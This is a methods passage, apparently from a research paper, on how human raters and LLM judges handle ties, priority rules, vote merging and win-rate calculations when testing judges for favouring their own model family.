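Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, told raters to use ties sparingly when comparing the multilingual model Aya with two other models. The raters still called a tie on 15% of pairs on average, while GPT-4, as judge, did so on 3%. So on at least 12% of all pairs, people called a tie and GPT-4 named a winner, even if every GPT-4 tie was also a human tie. The raters argued that "both bad" was the right verdict when two answers were wrong in different ways or didn't address the prompt.

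Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, instead defined a tie as two responses indistinguishable in quality. Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, compared about 100 pairs each without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge and the rater both named a winner on 198 of the 292 pairs. Both called a tie on 47, and only one of them called a tie on the remaining 47. The raters therefore called ties on between 16% and 32% of the pairs.

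The two studies compared different systems, so the wording may not explain the difference in tie rates. Tie counts also varied under a shared definition. By the same arithmetic, the English speaker called between 23 and 41 ties in 98 pairs, and the Korean speaker between 10 and 24. With only one rater per language, this could reflect differences in the answers or between the two raters.

The instructions work differently, though. Asking raters to call ties "sparingly" limits how often they should do so. A rater who has just called three ties may feel obliged to name a winner on the fourth pair, so the verdict depends partly on earlier pairs. "Indistinguishable" is about the answers themselves and sets no such limit, so the tie rate can rise when two systems are close. Raters must still decide how hard to look for a difference.

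A simple model shows how much the wording could matter when the answers stay the same. Suppose the difference that raters perceive between X and Y varies from pair to pair along a bell curve, with an average of 0.3 in X's favour and a standard deviation of 1. Raters call a tie when the difference, in either direction, is smaller than a threshold *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, then

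tie rate = Φ(*t* − 0.3) − Φ(−*t* − 0.3)

| Threshold *t* | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 31% | 15% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 21% | 37% | 60% |

Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the tie rate but lowers the win rate by only about one point. Agreement with a judge falls much more. A judge that always names a winner could match at most 85% of the human verdicts at the lower threshold and 63% at the higher one, even if it predicted people's preferences perfectly.

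In Yoon and colleagues' results, the judge and the raters disagreed on 67 pairs but picked opposite winners on only 20. On the other 47, one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. The researchers describe those 47 as agreement about which answer was better, but the side that called a tie didn't pick a better answer, so these pairs could hide some opposite preferences.

### Forced choice and graded scales

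In a forced choice, raters must name a winner even when they have no preference. Suppose they prefer X in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer Y in 20, and have no preference in the other 40. With three verdicts, X's win rate is 60%, counting each tie as half a win. If raters have to choose and pick at random on the undecided pairs, X's win rate still averages 60%, but it varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

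Raters with no preference may not pick at random. If X's answers are always longer, and these raters choose the longer answer, X's win rate rises to 80%. A judge with the same habit would then seem to match human preference, even though these raters didn't care about the extra length and used it only because they had to choose.

Forced choice picks up faint preferences that a tie would hide. If raters lean towards X in 26 of the 40 close pairs, and those leanings are real, the win rate of 66% is more informative than 60%. But a judge's bias is also most likely to decide the verdict in close pairs, and a tie records that people saw no reason to pick a winner. For a bias test, that record is usually more useful than a faint preference, provided the judge can declare ties too.

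Graded scales record the strength of a preference. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could label common faults. They then chose among five verdicts: the first answer was much better or slightly better, the second was much better or slightly better, or the two tied. The researchers counted both "much better" and "slightly better" as wins. Using all five verdicts in the win rate didn't change the ranking of the models, but the finer scale gave raters more confidence in their choices.

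An evaluator can collapse five steps into three afterwards, but can't recover the strength of a preference from three. But one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", which matters if the win rate weights them differently. Giving the judge and the raters the same scale also helps. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini five steps and the raters three. A rater with no "slightly better" option might call a small difference a tie, which could account for some of the 47 one-sided ties.

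### Training raters and combining their votes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used a codebook (a detailed set of rules) for a related task. Three paid annotators who knew the subject read two versions of a scientific sentence and the evidence behind it. They said which version, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, or that they couldn't tell. In some pairs a model had changed the strength or scope of the claim, and in others only the wording. The researchers mixed the two kinds of pair because an annotator who could tell them apart might work out the expected answer.

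The annotators first practised on shared examples and discussed them, and the researchers then discarded those labels. Discussion helps annotators apply the rules consistently, but it also means their practice votes are no longer independent. In a comparison of chatbot answers, practice would also cover which criteria take priority, so that annotators resolve conflicts between accuracy and readability in the same way.

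Each annotator then labelled all 478 pairs without seeing the others' labels, and the majority decided. Two pairs received three different labels and so had no final label. The original plan was for two people to label everything and a third to settle their disagreements. For 400 pairs, that would take about 930 labels instead of 1,200 if the first two people disagreed on a third of them. But the third person would see only the disputed pairs, whereas three full sets of labels can show that one person reads a rule differently from the others.

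Annotators also had to quote the words that went too far, so the researchers could examine why annotators disagreed. The software compared each quotation with the original text character by character, so it unexpectedly rejected correct labels when an annotator typed an ordinary hyphen or straight quotation marks instead of the characters in the original.

#### A minimum level of agreement

Before collecting any labels, Chen, Chen and colleagues decided that annotators must agree on at least 75% of verdicts for each type of edit. They would report any type below that level as not measurable and leave it out of the results. They used plain agreement instead of kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

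κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters. When an edit only made a sentence more formal, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, almost always that neither version claimed more. Kappa was only 0.324, because when nearly every label is "neither", chance alone produces about 96% agreement. A kappa threshold would have discarded some of the clearest items, but a threshold on plain agreement would easily pass annotators who answered "neither" without reading.

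Agreement averaged 85.2% overall, but two types of edit failed, with agreement of 68.9% and 40.4%. Both lengthened sentences and were intended to leave the claim unchanged. For example, one edit changed "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". In one batch of 46 lengthened sentences, one annotator said that 32 claimed either more or less than the original, while the other two annotators almost never said this. That annotator agreed well with the others on the main batch, so the disagreement wasn't due to carelessness. The codebook had no rule on whether a more precise name changes a claim.

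A majority vote alone would have hidden the problem, because the other two annotators would have outvoted the third each time. The researchers wrote a rule afterwards but didn't apply it to the existing labels. They excluded both types of edit as planned, and so lost the two that would have tested whether judges respond to extra length. A pilot with examples of every type might have exposed the gap in time to fix it.

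### The human labels in the four-family panel

Awuni and colleagues recruited three researchers as raters, all with graduate training in language processing and none connected with the authors. The raters labelled the 400 items as A, B or a tie, gave their confidence from 1 to 5, and could add notes. Awuni and colleagues hid the source of each answer so that raters couldn't favour a familiar name, though people who work with language models may recognise some families' style. Spreading the items over six pairings gave every family similar coverage but left only about 67 items per pairing.

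The researchers excluded one rater, who met all three exclusion criteria set in advance. This rater gave a confidence of 4 or 5 almost every time and wrote no notes, while the other two wrote at least 229 each. This rater's kappa with each of the others was 0.14 to 0.18, below the planned minimum of 0.40.

Low agreement alone would be a weak reason to exclude a rater, who may just have different taste, but the confidence scores and missing notes make carelessness more likely. The researchers also excluded the rater before analysing family preference, so they couldn't have done it for its effect on the result. But removing the rater who disagrees most always raises the reported agreement. Average kappa across all three pairs of raters was about 0.27, compared with 0.482 for the two who remained.

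Those two raters gave the same verdict on 266 of the 400 items, or 66.5%. The kappa of 0.482 implies that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement, so their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

Without a third rater, the other 134 items had no majority verdict, so the researchers used only the 266 on which both raters agreed. Requiring agreement protects the labels against one rater's mistakes. But it removed a third of the sample, probably including the closest comparisons, where a judge's family preference could most easily decide the winner. If the researchers had replaced the excluded rater, they could have kept many of these items.

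The researchers also tried counting the 134 disputed items as ties. The combined verdict of the four AI judges matched the human label on 57.1% of the 266 items the raters agreed on, and on 38.0% of all 400 when disputes counted as ties. Both percentages correspond to 152 matches, so the change only added 134 mismatches. In some of those disputes, one rater may have chosen A and the other B, with neither calling the answers equal.

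### Asking raters to approve the judge's score

Some researchers check a judge by showing people its score and asking whether they agree. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of small models that inspect photographs of factory products. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 overall and on four separate qualities. Five experts then reviewed 370 questions. They saw a correct reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's scores and explanation, and they agreed 93.8% of the time.

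The researchers considered blind scoring and acknowledged that it minimises anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. They decided against it because giving five related scores to hundreds of answers would tire the experts. None of the five experts had worked on the benchmark's questions or reference answers, so they had no work of their own to defend, but they could still anchor on GPT-5's score.

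In one example, a model correctly described a chip on the rim of a bottle but didn't say where on the rim it was. GPT-5 gave the answer 4 out of 5 and explained that the location was missing. An expert who would have given it a 3 might well accept the 4 after reading that explanation. If every expert accepted any score within one point of their own, a judge could add a full point to answers from its own model family and the experts would still agree with it 100% of the time.

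The same problem affects pairwise verdicts. Suppose a judge and people agree on 60 of 100 pairs, and people see no difference between the answers in the other 40. The judge prefers its own family's answer in 30 of those 40. Blind raters would call all 40 ties, which count as 20 wins if each tie is half a win, so the comparison would show that the judge's win rate for its family is 10 points too high. Raters who saw the judge's choices and reasons might accept all 40 verdicts, and the comparison would then show no gap.

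Choosing blind between two answers also takes less effort than giving five separate scores, so it avoids much of the fatigue that worried Arunan and colleagues. An evaluator who wants people's opinion of the judge's explanation can show it after they vote and leave the original vote unchanged.

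## Priority rules for deciding which answer wins

Two careful raters can compare the same two answers blind and still pick different winners. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and why. Answer A correctly gives about 70°C but buries the explanation in a dense paragraph. Answer B explains clearly how low air pressure lowers the boiling point, but gives 85°C. Both raters may agree that A is more accurate and B is clearer, yet choose differently because one cares most about accuracy and the other about clarity. Many of the judges in Cao and colleagues' study disagreed in this way.

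If each rater decides alone which criteria matter most, the verdicts reflect the raters' priorities as well as the quality of the answers. A priority rule ranks the criteria in advance, so that a difference on a higher-ranked criterion decides the winner.

### Applying the rule

Suppose the order is instruction following, then accuracy, then clarity. The rater works through each pair like this:

1. Compare the answers on instruction following. If one is materially better, it wins and the comparison ends.
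2. Otherwise, compare them on accuracy in the same way.
3. Otherwise, compare them on clarity.
4. If none of these separates the answers, declare a tie.

Both Everest answers give a temperature and a reason, so they follow the instructions equally well. B's temperature is wrong by 15 degrees, so A wins on accuracy and the rater never considers clarity. If B had said 71°C, the error would be too small to matter, and B would win on clarity. If the answers were also equally clear, they would tie.

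Which answer wins depends heavily on which differences raters count as material. A rater who counts the difference between 70°C and 71°C will pick A where a rater who ignores it picks B, so raters need examples of differences too small to count. They also need to know which criterion covers each fault.

### Rules in published datasets

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected human comparisons to train models that score answers. Raters were to prioritize instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Leaving out a table the user had asked for broke an instruction, but a table the user hadn't asked for counted only as formatting. Raters were to search the internet when unsure of a fact.

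Raters could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call two acceptable answers equal, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. When everything else was equal, the shorter answer won. This rule would distort a test for length bias. Suppose X's answers are always longer, and raters prefer X in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer Y in 40 and see no difference in the other 20. Y wins those 20, so X's win rate is 40%. A judge that agreed with the raters on the first 80 pairs and called the rest ties would give X 50%, and would seem to favour long answers by 10 points.

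Raters still disagreed under the rule. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying votes, tasks on which raters remained far apart, and tasks with no clear overall preference. The higher figure covers only the remaining pairs, so it can't show how well the rule works on difficult ones.

A successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity of language could decide the winner only if everything else was tied. This order is less strict than it looks because the helpfulness rating already takes account of all the other criteria, so a rater can weigh accuracy against clarity before reaching the second step.

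Under the guidelines, raters should also weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The first answer wins despite having more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know who won the tournament.

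The raters' written explanations suggest that lower-ranked criteria still influenced their choices. About 49% of the explanations contained a keyword related to correctness, about 50% contained one related to coherence, and 31% contained one related to length or detail. These counts can't prove that anyone broke the rule, since a rater who calls an answer "detailed" may mean it is more complete.

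The same team may need different priority orders for different purposes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human preferences. Raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when comparing answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague's weight. One answer provides it, and the other declines and offers a kinder joke. The cruel joke could win under the training order and lose under the evaluation order, even if raters' opinions of both answers stayed the same.

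The evaluation order applied to "most tasks", so raters had to recognise exceptions. Literal truth hardly matters in the instructions' example of a story about a wise frog. When little is at stake, an evaluator might also want a much more helpful answer to beat a slightly more accurate one. Raters would then have to agree on what "much" and "slightly" mean, which brings back some of the disagreement the rule was meant to prevent.

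Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had raters rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so that they didn't have to weigh helpfulness against safety. Detailed instructions for making an illegal drug could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every answer that was safe in all 14 harm categories had to rank above every answer that wasn't.

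If raters rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, an evaluator can later prioritize either one using the same labels, which isn't possible with a single overall verdict. But raters have to make two comparisons, and the evaluator still needs a rule for picking a winner when the rankings conflict. Raters also still often disagreed when asked about one quality at a time, agreeing on 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons.

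### Leaving the weights open

Some researchers want to record people's own priorities. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to compare long AI-written research reports on how well they met the request and how useful, complete and coherent they were. The researchers set no fixed weights for these qualities because they wanted the data to capture how people trade them off on different questions. For example, someone asking about a legal dispute might need every relevant exception, while someone asking for a short briefing might not.

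When the four qualities favoured different answers, the experts had to break the tie using a set order of priority: meeting the request, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. The weight an expert gives each quality matters only when the qualities conflict, so this rule may have settled many of the trade-offs that the researchers wanted to observe. Experts may also have applied the rule differently, because the instructions don't make clear whether to use it whenever two qualities conflict or only when an expert can't reach an overall judgement.

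Two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and all three experts who labelled a pair agreed 57.8% of the time. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so many comparisons were close. Nobody compared the same reports under a strict order of priorities, which would show how much of the disagreement came from experts having different priorities.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a way to set weights for each prompt. A language model compares criteria two at a time and picks the more important one for that prompt, or rates them equal. A fixed ratio turns each comparison into a number. With two criteria and a ratio of 3, for example, accuracy would get a weight of 0.75 and clarity 0.25 on a prompt where accuracy matters more. An answer that scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity would total 7. A second answer that scores 7 for accuracy and 8 for clarity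 would total 7.25 and win, although the first would win under a strict accuracy-first rule.

Weighting the criteria can let a large advantage in clarity outweigh a small one in accuracy. In a test for judge bias, though, people should choose the weights. If a Qwen model chose them, it could favour the qualities in which Qwen's answers are strong, and the standard for judging Qwen would then include that preference.

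### How a threshold can create a cycle

Ignoring small differences has an odd consequence when there are more than two answers. Suppose accuracy decides only if the scores differ by more than one point, and style decides otherwise. Three answers to the same prompt have these scores out of 10:

| Answer | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 9 | 2 |
| R | 8 | 3 |

P and Q differ by only one point on accuracy, so Q wins on style. For the same reason, R beats Q. But P and R differ by two points on accuracy, so P beats R. Each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is best.

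The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and called it a lexicographic semiorder. He imagined an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and the more experienced one otherwise. The rule is attractive when the main measurement is unreliable, as accuracy ratings are, because a small difference may just be noise.

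Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. His five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1 in 24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session. They chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

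Six of the eight had cyclical preferences. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time when comparing the two ends of the range. Another described switching from prizes to probabilities when the difference in odds was large, but wasn't sure that this could produce a cycle.

Because Tversky chose participants who were likely to show the effect, we can't tell from his experiment how common it is. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on the gambling results. Regenwetter and two colleagues concluded that the choices fit preferences that vary from time to time but never form a cycle. This dispute is about how people behave when nobody gives them a rule. Raters who followed the one-point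 rule exactly would still choose Q over P, R over Q and P over R every time.

Cycles matter when an evaluator ranks systems by comparing them all with a common baseline. If three systems typically wrote answers like P, Q and R, and Q was the baseline, P would lose to Q and R would beat it. The leaderboard would put R above P, even though P beats R directly. A test with only two systems can't produce a cycle.

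An evaluator can avoid cycles by sorting answers into accuracy bands before comparing them. If scores of 9 and 10 form one band and 7 and 8 another, P and Q count as equally accurate, and both beat R. Q beats P on style, so the order is Q, P, R. The drawback is that a one-point difference decides between Q and R but not between P and Q. Letting any difference in accuracy decide would also prevent cycles but would give small rating errors more influence. Weighted totals can't produce a cycle either, because each answer gets a single number.

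A judge that follows the one-point rule perfectly can still produce a cycle, so an evaluator should check the rule before treating a cycle as a sign of an unreliable judge, as researchers sometimes do. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that language models' pairwise preferences are frequently cyclical. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this inconsistency by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to fit a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For P, Q and R, the count is one even if the judge followed the rule perfectly, because reversing the verdict between P and R gives the order R, Q, P.

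### How often doctors' preferences reflected safety

Without a priority rule, an overall preference may be a poor measure of the quality an evaluator cares about most. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer* with clinicians who compared medical answers blind. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where a negative score meant a clinically significant problem. The researchers could therefore compare clinicians' votes with their own scores in 5,168 comparisons.

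They calculated two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which it scored no higher, which includes equal scores. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of equal scores:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
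|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of votes and no more accurate in 39.0%. In 19.8%, it had no advantage on any criterion available for that pair. Few of the votes without a safety advantage went to the less safe answer, however. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time.

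A rule that puts harmlessness first would therefore have reversed only about 4% of the votes, if any difference in score counted as material. When two answers are equally safe, such a rule requires choosing the clearer one. But the true number of conflicts could be higher, because a five-step scale can hide small differences and clinicians may have given better scores to the answers they already preferred.

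Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than a model with no features, the two groups scored 0.588 and 0.551. A model with all the features scored only 0.731, far below the sum of the two scores, so the groups contain much of the same information. In medicine, completeness is also more than presentation, because an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is unsafe.

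The researchers then reversed every vote in which the rejected answer had scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and ranked the models again. In effect, they applied a priority rule after the vote. The order changed, but the models hadn't all answered the same questions, so neither ranking reliably shows which model is safest.

A win rate doesn't measure safety, even under a rule that puts safety first. Suppose X wins 60 of 100 pairs, 10 on safety and 50 on clarity because the answers in those 50 were equally safe. The 60% win rate mostly reflects clarity. Raters can show this by recording which criterion decided each pair.

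### Giving the judge the same rule

When human raters follow a priority rule, the win rate measures their preference under that rule, much as style-adjusted votes estimate preference between answers of similar style. Raters told to put accuracy first will choose answer A about Everest even if they would rather read B. If the AI judge is told only to pick the better answer, part of any gap between its win rate and the human one may come from the difference in instructions.

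When human raters and an AI judge prioritize criteria differently, the gap in win rates can look like same-family preference. Suppose a Qwen judge compares 100 Qwen answers with another family's. In 30 pairs, the Qwen answer is clearer but materially less accurate. In the other 70, accuracy and clarity don't conflict, and both the raters and the judge choose Qwen in 35. Raters who put accuracy first reject Qwen in all 30 conflicting pairs, so its win rate is 35%. The judge, whose prompt doesn't rank the criteria, chooses Qwen in 20 of those 30, for a win rate of 55%. A judge from any other family would produce the same 20-point gap if it gave clarity the same weight.

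The evaluator can test whether the instructions caused the gap by running the judge again with the raters' rule. If Qwen's win rate falls to 37%, the instructions accounted for 18 of the 20 points. If it stays at 55%, the judge may favour Qwen, but it may also have missed the factual errors or failed to apply the rule. A column comparison with judges from other families, all using the same rule, would help separate these explanations.

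Published comparisons don't always give human and AI judges the same instructions. In the research-report study, Lv and colleagues gave their experts detailed definitions and a tie-breaking order, but gave GPT-5 a general prompt that, like the MT-Bench prompt, doesn't rank its criteria. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority verdict on 59.9% of pairs. The experts' own agreement rate was 71.4%, but that figure compares individual experts with each other, not with the majority. Some of GPT-5's disagreement may come from the difference in instructions, but the researchers didn't test GPT-5 with the experts' guidelines.

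Another of their results suggests that the choice of criteria matters. They used a Qwen3 model to write weighted criteria for each question, and another model scored the reports on those criteria. The report that experts preferred scored higher in 58.5% of pairs. After the researchers trained the Qwen3 model to write criteria that reproduced the experts' choices, the figure rose to 65.7% on questions not used in that training.

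The judge's prompt in *HelpSteer3-Preference* also lists the factors without the order of priority that the human raters used. The mismatch may matter less there because the researchers trained the judge on the raters' verdicts, so it could learn their priorities. An ordinary commercial judge isn't trained on those verdicts and depends on its prompt.

The judge and the raters need the same exceptions, tie options and examples of immaterial differences, as well as the same priority order. If only the raters can search the internet, the judge may miss an error they find, even though both follow the same rule.

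A criterion's position in the list may also affect how a language model scores it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and varied the order of the criteria in the prompt. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's position significantly affected its score. A numbered list of priorities could therefore change the accuracy score a judge gives an answer, as well as how much accuracy counts in the verdict. To check for this, an evaluator can state the priorities in words and vary the order in which the prompt defines the criteria.

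A more controlled method is to ask the judge and the raters for a separate verdict on each criterion, using a separate query for each of the judge's verdicts, and then have a short script apply the priority rule. This requires more verdicts, but the script always follows the order, and the evaluator can see which criterion caused a disagreement. If the judge rates the two Everest temperatures as equally accurate, it has missed a factual error. If it rates A as more accurate but picks B when asked for an overall winner, it is giving clarity more weight than the raters' rule allows.

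## Comparing human and judge win rates when there are ties

Once people and the judge have compared the same pairs under the same rules, the evaluator can calculate a win rate from each set of verdicts and subtract one from the other. The difference also depends on how the evaluator combines several people's votes and how it counts ties. Either choice can create a gap between the judge and people, or hide one.

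### Turning several votes into one verdict

The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is to score each vote as 1 for X, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for Y, then take the average. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, used a third method. They had language models play US Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer, as in the practice hearings known as moot courts. Law students and graduate students working on AI and law then compared pairs of responses, some of which came from real transcripts. They chose the more realistic one, called a tie or marked both as bad. When several students had judged the same pair, the researchers merged their votes like this:

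- If everyone agreed, that verdict stood.
- If anyone marked both responses as bad, the pair counted as bad.
- If some students called a tie and the rest preferred the same response, that response won.
- If students preferred opposite responses, the pair counted as a disagreement, which the researchers later treated as a tie.

The three methods can give different results for the same votes:

| Three people's votes | Majority | Average score for X | Moot-court rule |
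|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, Y | X wins | 0.67 | Tie (disagreement) |
| X, tie, tie | Tie | 0.67 | X wins |
| X, Y, tie | No majority | 0.50 | Tie (disagreement) |

Majority votes also exaggerate small preferences. Suppose 60% of readers prefer X on every pair. Averaging the votes gives X a win rate of about 60%, however many people vote on each pair. Taking the majority vote gives X about 65% with three voters per pair and about 98% with 101. A judge that reported 65% would match the three-voter majority result but be 5 points above the average. An evaluator who wants to know how often a reader would choose X should therefore average the votes.

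Some evaluators drop pairs without a clear majority. Jin and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three of their five raters agreed, so they dropped pairs with a 2–2–1 split. Like the agreement rule in the four-family panel, this rule probably removes many of the closest pairs.

How closely a judge matches human preference also depends on which people vote. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the votes of experts and crowd workers on MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 answer pairs. When the two groups' majorities differed, a Qwen3.6 judge matched the crowd on 46.3% of pairs and the experts on 34.0%. Another Qwen3.6 model and Gemma 4 also agreed with the crowd more often.

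### Shared indifference and opposed preferences

From the merged verdicts, the moot-court researchers calculated two win rates:

strict win rate = wins ÷ all comparisons

weighted win rate = (wins + ½ × (ties + disagreements)) ÷ all comparisons

Both formulas include the "bad" pairs in the total but give neither side credit for them, so an average system scores less than 50%. The real justices' responses had a weighted win rate of 41.1%, only 1.3 points below the average of 42.4% across the real responses and the eight AI systems.

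The weighted formula can also give similar win rates to very different results. The real justices' responses had 11 ties and 22 disagreements, while those of a GPT-4o system with search tools had 28 ties and 4 disagreements. The totals are 33 and 32, and the weighted win rates are 41.1% and 40.1%. But in those pairs, students mostly saw no difference between the GPT-4o system's responses and the alternatives, whereas they often had opposite opinions about the real justices' responses. Part of this contrast could come from how many students judged each pair, since a pair judged by only one student can't produce a disagreement.

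Either system will do if readers are indifferent. But if half of them want a short answer and half want a long one, either system will disappoint half the readers, and letting them set the length may be better.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found opposed preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, excluding those where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. In a sample of the MultiPref disagreements that the researchers studied by hand, differences over the right amount of detail contributed to 38%, and errors in the answers contributed to 14%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or in how people read the request, which more careful raters wouldn't remove.

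The researchers also gave the pairs to an AI judge. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs with opposed preferences, about as often as when people agreed on a winner (73.1%). It named a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called a tie. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of the pairs with opposed preferences and 51.9% of the agreed ties, a much smaller difference.

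When a judge names a winner on a tied pair, it is responding to something people don't value if they are indifferent, or picking the answer one group prefers if they are divided. If a judge's own model family writes long answers and the judge always picks the answer preferred by readers who like long ones, its family gains a win on every divided pair. Reporting the two kinds of tie separately shows where such gains come from.

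The judge's ties need the same treatment. Some may be cases where the judge declared a tie, and others may be cases where its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

### Three ways to count the ties

Suppose people and a judge compare 200 pairs of answers from X, a model from the judge's own family, and Y, a model from another family. People prefer X in 80 pairs, prefer Y in 80 and call 40 ties. The judge prefers X in 104, prefers Y in 76 and calls 20 ties.

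| How ties count | People's win rate for X | Judge's win rate for X | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As half a win | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| As no win (outright wins only) | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Dropped | 50% | 57.8% | 7.8 |

The verdicts are the same in every row. Counting only outright wins gives the largest gap because that gap includes both the judge's lean towards X and its lower tie rate. The judge's tie rate is 10 points lower than people's, which adds half of that, 5 points, to the gap for each system. The gap is 7 + 5 = 12 points for X and −7 + 5 = −2 points for Y.

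A judge that favors neither model would therefore still show a gap from human win rates. If it preferred each model in 90 pairs and called 20 ties, its outright win rate for X would be 45%, against 40% from people. This matters in practice because tie rates vary widely between judges. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B called ties in up to 92% of comparisons when asked to reason step by step, while larger models called fewer. Adding worked examples to the prompt sharply reduced ties for some of the models that called the most.

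Dropping ties causes a different problem, because it changes win rates by an amount that depends on how many ties there are. Compared with counting each tie as half a win, it divides the win rate's distance from 50% by the share of pairs that have a winner. Suppose people prefer X in 90 of 200 pairs, prefer Y in 30 and call 80 ties. A judge agrees with them on the 120 pairs where they chose a winner, but of the 80 tied pairs, it picks X in 20, picks Y in 20 and calls only 40 ties. With ties counted as half a win, X's win rate is 65% for both people and the judge. With ties dropped, it is 75% for people and 69% for the judge, so the judge appears to be biased against X.

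*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much the treatment of ties matters for human votes from Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of systems with at least 200 votes that weren't ties, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of 50%. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates the lead most when the systems are close. At the 10th percentile of leads, the winner was 13.3 points above 50% with ties dropped, 10.5 points with each tie counted as half a win, and 9.3 points with every tie counted against the system listed first. The number of votes needed to detect the lead reliably was 186, 300, and 385, respectively.

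For a bias test, the safest convention is to count each tie as half a win, because the win rate is then the same whether a rater declares ties or splits those comparisons evenly between the two systems. The evaluator should still publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate the win rate under other conventions.

### Testing the gap pair by pair

A gap of 7 points in 200 pairs could be chance. To find out, the evaluator needs to know which pairs the judge and people disagreed on, as well as the totals. Here is one set of verdicts that fits the example:

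| | Judge prefers X | Judge calls a tie | Judge prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People prefer X** | 59 | 6 | 15 | 80 |
| **People call a tie** | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| **People prefer Y** | 25 | 6 | 49 | 80 |
| **Total** | 104 | 20 | 76 | 200 |

For each pair, the evaluator scores both verdicts as 1 for X, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for Y, then subtracts the human score from the judge's. If the judge preferred X, the difference is 1 when people preferred Y and 0.5 when they called a tie. The judge's score was higher than the human score in 51 pairs, lower in 33 and equal in 116. The differences add up to 14, and dividing that by 200 pairs gives the gap of 7 points.

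The standard deviation of these differences is 0.5, so

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √200 = 0.069

The interval runs from about 0 to 14 points. It barely excludes a judge with no lean, and it includes one that adds about 14 points to its family's win rate.

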